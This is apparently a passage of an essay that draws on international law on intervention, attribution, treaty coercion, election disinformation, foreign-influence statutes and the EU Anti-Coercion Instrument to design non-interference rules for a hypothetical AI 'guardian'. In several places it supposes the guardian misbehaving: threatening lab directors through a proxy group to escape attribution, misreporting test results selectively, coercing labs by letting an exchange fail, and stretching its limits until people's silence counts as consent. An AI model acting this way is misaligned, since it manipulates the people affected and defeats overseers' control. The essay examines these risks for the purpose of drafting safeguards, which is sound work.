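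International law also restricts who can consent to intervention. A government may invite another state to help, but the opposition may not, because otherwise any state could find somebody to invite it in. Guardians would raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If a worried technician asks the guardian to stop her director's experiment, the clause has to specify whether her request counts as consent.

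International law's ban covers only matters that a state may decide freely. Most of the wordings considered so far have no similar requirement and concentrate on methods and effects. The requirement also gives less protection than it appears to. In 1923, the Court's predecessor held that the range of matters reserved to a state depends on the development of international relations, so it shrinks as states sign more treaties. A guardian could likewise argue that an experiment with some chance of starting an epidemic was never the laboratory's decision alone. Unless the clause listed the protected decisions in advance, the guardian would end up deciding which ones were protected.

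### Rebels, militias and effective control

Nicaragua also wanted the Court to hold the United States responsible for killings and kidnappings by the contras. The judges accepted that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, and had helped to choose targets and plan operations, but found that this did not make the contras' crimes American acts. That would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the particular operations in which the crimes happened. The Court did hold the United States responsible for attacks on Nicaraguan ports and oil installations by a smaller group of Latin Americans, because American agents had paid and directly instructed them.

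In 1999, the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this test as too strict. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, had been convicted of crimes against civilians, and some of the charges depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia. The judges held that a state's "overall control" of an organized armed group is enough. The state must finance, train or equip the group and help plan its general military activity, but it need not order each act. For individuals and unorganized groups, the judges still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards.

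The difference between the tests would matter to a guardian that works through a campaign group. If the guardian funds the group, supplies its data and helps plan its activities for the year, but lets the group decide which directors to threaten, the threats would be attributed to the guardian under the overall-control test but not under the effective-control test. The stricter effective-control test would therefore give a guardian a reason to leave the final decision to someone else, as would some criminal-law rules on intermediaries.

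In 2007, the International Court of Justice returned to the effective control test in a case over the massacre at Srebrenica, and did not attribute the genocide there to Serbia. It said that the overall control test stretched the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility almost to breaking point. But it held that Serbia had broken a separate duty to *prevent* genocide, because Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it. A similar duty for a guardian would conflict with a non-interference clause, because the more influence the guardian had over people, the more often it would have to use it.

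For drafters, the most useful part of the Nicaragua judgment is that the United States breached the ban on intervention by helping the contras, even though the court did not find that it had effective control over them. The help itself was the breach, whoever was responsible for what the contras did with it. The 1970 declaration also forbids states to "organize, assist, foment, finance, incite or tolerate" armed subversion in another state. A guardian's clause could likewise ban named kinds of help, and an inspector would then have to trace only what the guardian gave and to whom. Drafters should probably leave out "tolerate", though, because it would oblige the guardian to police everyone else.

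### Economic pressure and the law of treaties

Governments again had to choose between a short list and a wide ban when they wrote the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The convention names misconduct that can undo a state's consent to a treaty, including fraud, bribery of its negotiator and threats against that negotiator. Article 52 adds that a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the Charter's principles.

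Nineteen states, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed extending Article 52 to economic and political pressure. Many had recently been colonies, and they argued that a threat to a poor country's trade could take away its freedom of choice as completely as a threat of invasion. Western governments replied that nobody could say where pressure ended and ordinary bargaining began. Since richer countries nearly always have more to offer or withhold, a state that regretted a treaty could claim that economic pressure had made it sign.

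The two sides compromised by leaving Article 52 unchanged and attaching a separate declaration to the conference's final act. The declaration condemns military, political or economic pressure to make a state conclude a treaty, but does not make the resulting treaty void. Under the convention, a state may challenge a treaty's validity only on the grounds listed there. This makes explicit the usual presumption that a list excludes whatever it omits.

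This compromise kept treaties stable, which matters to weak states as well as strong ones. It also let everyone condemn economic pressure without giving anything up. A guardian's designers might be tempted to do the same, with a binding ban on force and a preamble that deplores subtler kinds of influence. The preamble would not constrain a system that searches for whatever best serves its goal within its binding rules.

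### Elections and disinformation

Because the Nicaragua judgment made coercion an essential element of unlawful intervention, lawyers have had to ask whether lying to a country's voters can coerce the country. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations by international experts, defines coercion fairly narrowly as an act designed to deprive a state of its freedom of choice. It distinguishes coercion from persuasion, criticism and propaganda. Hacking into a vote count to change the result would qualify as coercion, but an unwelcome broadcast would not.

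Governments agree that hacking another country's vote count violates the ban on intervention, but they disagree about much of what else the ban covers. Brian Egan, the US State Department's legal adviser, said in November 2016 that manipulating another country's election results would clearly break the rule. In 2019, the Dutch government described coercion as compelling a state to do something it would not do voluntarily, but admitted that the definition was not yet fully settled.

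Other states have gone further. Norway said in 2021 that a state may break the rule if it tries to alter an election result by stealing confidential documents and releasing them to sway public opinion. New Zealand said in 2020 that a prolonged disinformation campaign could break it by seriously undermining another country's response to a pandemic. Germany said in 2021 that disinformation could do so if it deliberately incites riots and so disrupts an election, which it compared to support for insurgents. In 2022, Britain's attorney general, Suella Braverman, based the test on whether a state has lost its "freedom of control" over a matter that is its own to decide.

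The British wording is the most interesting for a guardian, because a victim can lose control of a decision without feeling any pressure. A director who overlooks a ticked "postpone" box has arguably lost control of her booking, though nothing compelled her. The wording could also cover too much. A losing government may feel that a true report that changed the election result took away its control, and an authoritarian government can describe almost any foreign criticism that way. In 2020, Iran's armed forces counted "engineering the public opinions" on the eve of an election as a gross intervention.

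States have also been slow to apply the rule to real cases of disinformation. When Barack Obama imposed sanctions on Russia over its interference in the 2016 American election, he accused it of violating established international norms of behaviour rather than of unlawful intervention. One likely reason is that powerful states want to remain free to use the same methods. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 elections between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union, later Russia, intervened to help one side.

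### National laws against covert influence

National legislatures have found it easier to ban covert or deceptive foreign influence, without having to call it coercion. Their laws are the closest real equivalents of a manner-based clause. The oldest well-known example, the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, allows people to lobby for a foreign government but requires them to register and disclose whom they work for.

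Australia's 2018 law on foreign interference created an offence punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove a link to a foreign government or similar body, an intention to influence politics or bring about certain other results, and conduct that is covert, deceptive or threatening. A foreign ambassador who argues openly for a trade deal commits no offence, even if the argument persuades many members of parliament.

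The first person convicted under the law, Di Sanh Duong, had arranged a A$37,450 donation to a Melbourne hospital in 2020, with a government minister present. The prosecution argued that Duong wanted to cultivate the minister for the benefit of the Chinese Communist Party, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of preparing an act of foreign interference. The case shows that a manner-based rule can reach a legal, harmless-looking step in a longer plan if someone can prove the plan. The prosecution relied partly on intercepted phone calls, but a guardian may leave no such evidence because it need not discuss its intentions with anyone.

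The foreign interference offence in Britain's National Security Act 2023 also combines several tests. To commit it, a person must act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one, use a prohibited method, and either aim at a prohibited effect or be reckless about causing one. Prohibited methods include coercion and misrepresentation. Under the Act, a person can misrepresent a matter through the way they present information, even if some or all of it is true. This wording deals with selective truth better than a plain ban on lies. It would cover a guardian that reported one failed test out of 20 as though it were typical, provided that inspectors knew about the other 19.

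Disclosure laws have a poor record when the party that writes them also wants to silence people. Russia's law on "foreign agents" began in 2012 by requiring certain organizations that took foreign money to register. The government later widened the law, and from 2022 it could apply the label to anyone it considered to be under foreign influence, even without payment. A guardian that enforced disclosure rules against its critics could do something similar, so the duty should fall on the guardian alone.

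### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union wrote its own definition of economic coercion after China put pressure on Lithuania. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* explains that China retaliated informally against Lithuanian trade in 2021 in a dispute over Taiwan's representation in Vilnius. Informal measures are useful to a state because it can deny that they are a policy.

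Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, economic coercion exists when three things are true:

- a country outside the EU applies, or threatens to apply, a measure that affects trade or investment;
- it does so to make the EU or a member state adopt, change, stop or refrain from a particular act;
- it thereby interferes in their legitimate sovereign choices.

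A "measure" can be an action or an omission, so a country can coerce the EU by withholding something. The protected acts include merely expressing a position. Officials must also consider how severe the pressure is, whether it is part of a pattern, how far it intrudes on sovereignty, whether the other country has a legitimate and internationally recognized concern, and whether that country first tried in good faith to settle the matter.

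The definition covers some conduct that the Nicaragua judgment did not prohibit. Ending aid or trade is not automatically coercive, but it can be if a country does it to extract a particular decision. The same idea would cover a guardian that let the laboratories' exchange fail in order to make them drop an experiment. Its motive would again be hard to prove, but a pattern of interference would be better evidence than one failed exchange. The factor about legitimate concerns is more dangerous, because a guardian charged with preventing catastrophes could nearly always cite at least one of the regulation's examples, which include peace and security, human rights and the environment.

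If the pressure continues, the EU can respond with measures such as tariffs or limits on access to public contracts, but only after several stages. The European Commission normally takes up to four months to examine the case. The Council, in which the member states vote, then decides whether coercion exists, normally within ten weeks. The EU then holds talks with the other country and makes a further assessment, for which the regulation generally allows up to six months. A full procedure could take about a year, although the rules allow faster action in some cases.

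The EU had not used the instrument by October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟新贸易武器剑指中国* (2026). It came closest in January, when Donald Trump threatened eight European countries with additional 10 per cent tariffs over Greenland. Some governments considered using what Hajdari (2026) called the EU's "economic kill-switch power", but Trump withdrew the threat. The instrument may have helped deter him, but the sequence of events doesn't prove it. In November, Zurstrassen and Schaupp argued in *Europe needs new trade tools* (2026) that the instrument was already powerful enough and that the open question was whether member states could agree to use it.

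The voting rule helps explain why they have not. A finding of coercion needs a qualified majority, which includes at least 15 of the 27 member states. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 think-tank paper by Lukas Schaupp, examined 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against member states since 2016. Even the broadest episode directly targeted or particularly exposed only seven states, and 12 member states appear in no episode. The victims therefore always need votes from governments that have little to gain from a finding and may fear retaliation.

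Schaupp proposes that the Commission should have to open an examination when published indicators are met, and should then decide whether coercion has occurred. Member states would keep control over retaliation. Separating the finding from the response would also suit a guardian. If the only response to a breach is to switch the guardian off, overseers who depend on it for protection from epidemics will be reluctant to find that a breach has occurred. A body that only establishes the facts can be more honest, particularly if unaffected laboratories cannot vote to stop it.

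### Equals, courts and countermeasures

International law's preference for narrow bans is weaker evidence about how to restrict guardians than it looks. The governments that kept economic pressure out of Article 2(4) and Article 52 were writing rules for themselves, and many wanted to keep using that pressure. The people who write a guardian's clause have no such interest, and can forbid the guardian things that no government would give up. They still face the objection that a wide ban would also outlaw diplomacy or useful warnings.

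The bans also work, to the extent that they do, because states are rough equals. They differ enormously in power, but even a small state can usually find allies, appeal to a court or make things harder for an aggressor. Under customary law, a wronged state may take countermeasures, breaking some of its own obligations to the wrongdoer, in proportion to the injury, until the wrong stops. A state tempted to interfere in its neighbours' affairs also wants them to stay out of its own.

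Even so, enforcement often fails, though nearly every state accepts the rule in principle. In the Nicaragua case, the court ruled clearly for Nicaragua, the weaker side. The United States had withdrawn before the judges heard the merits, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a government friendlier to Washington had taken office.

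A guardian would have no equals, and no court could compel it to appear. A laboratory could not retaliate against it, because the guardian needs nothing the laboratory could withhold and has no private affairs to interfere with. The guardian's own goals, or controls that people put in place before switching it on, would have to do what reciprocity and countermeasures do for states.

Customary law can also change when enough states behave in a certain way and come to accept it as lawful, and a state that never protests may lose its right to complain. This lets states adapt their rules to new conditions without negotiating a treaty. A guardian's clause should not work this way, because the guardian could act slightly outside it for years, in ways that people failed to notice or had learned to like, and then cite their silence as consent.
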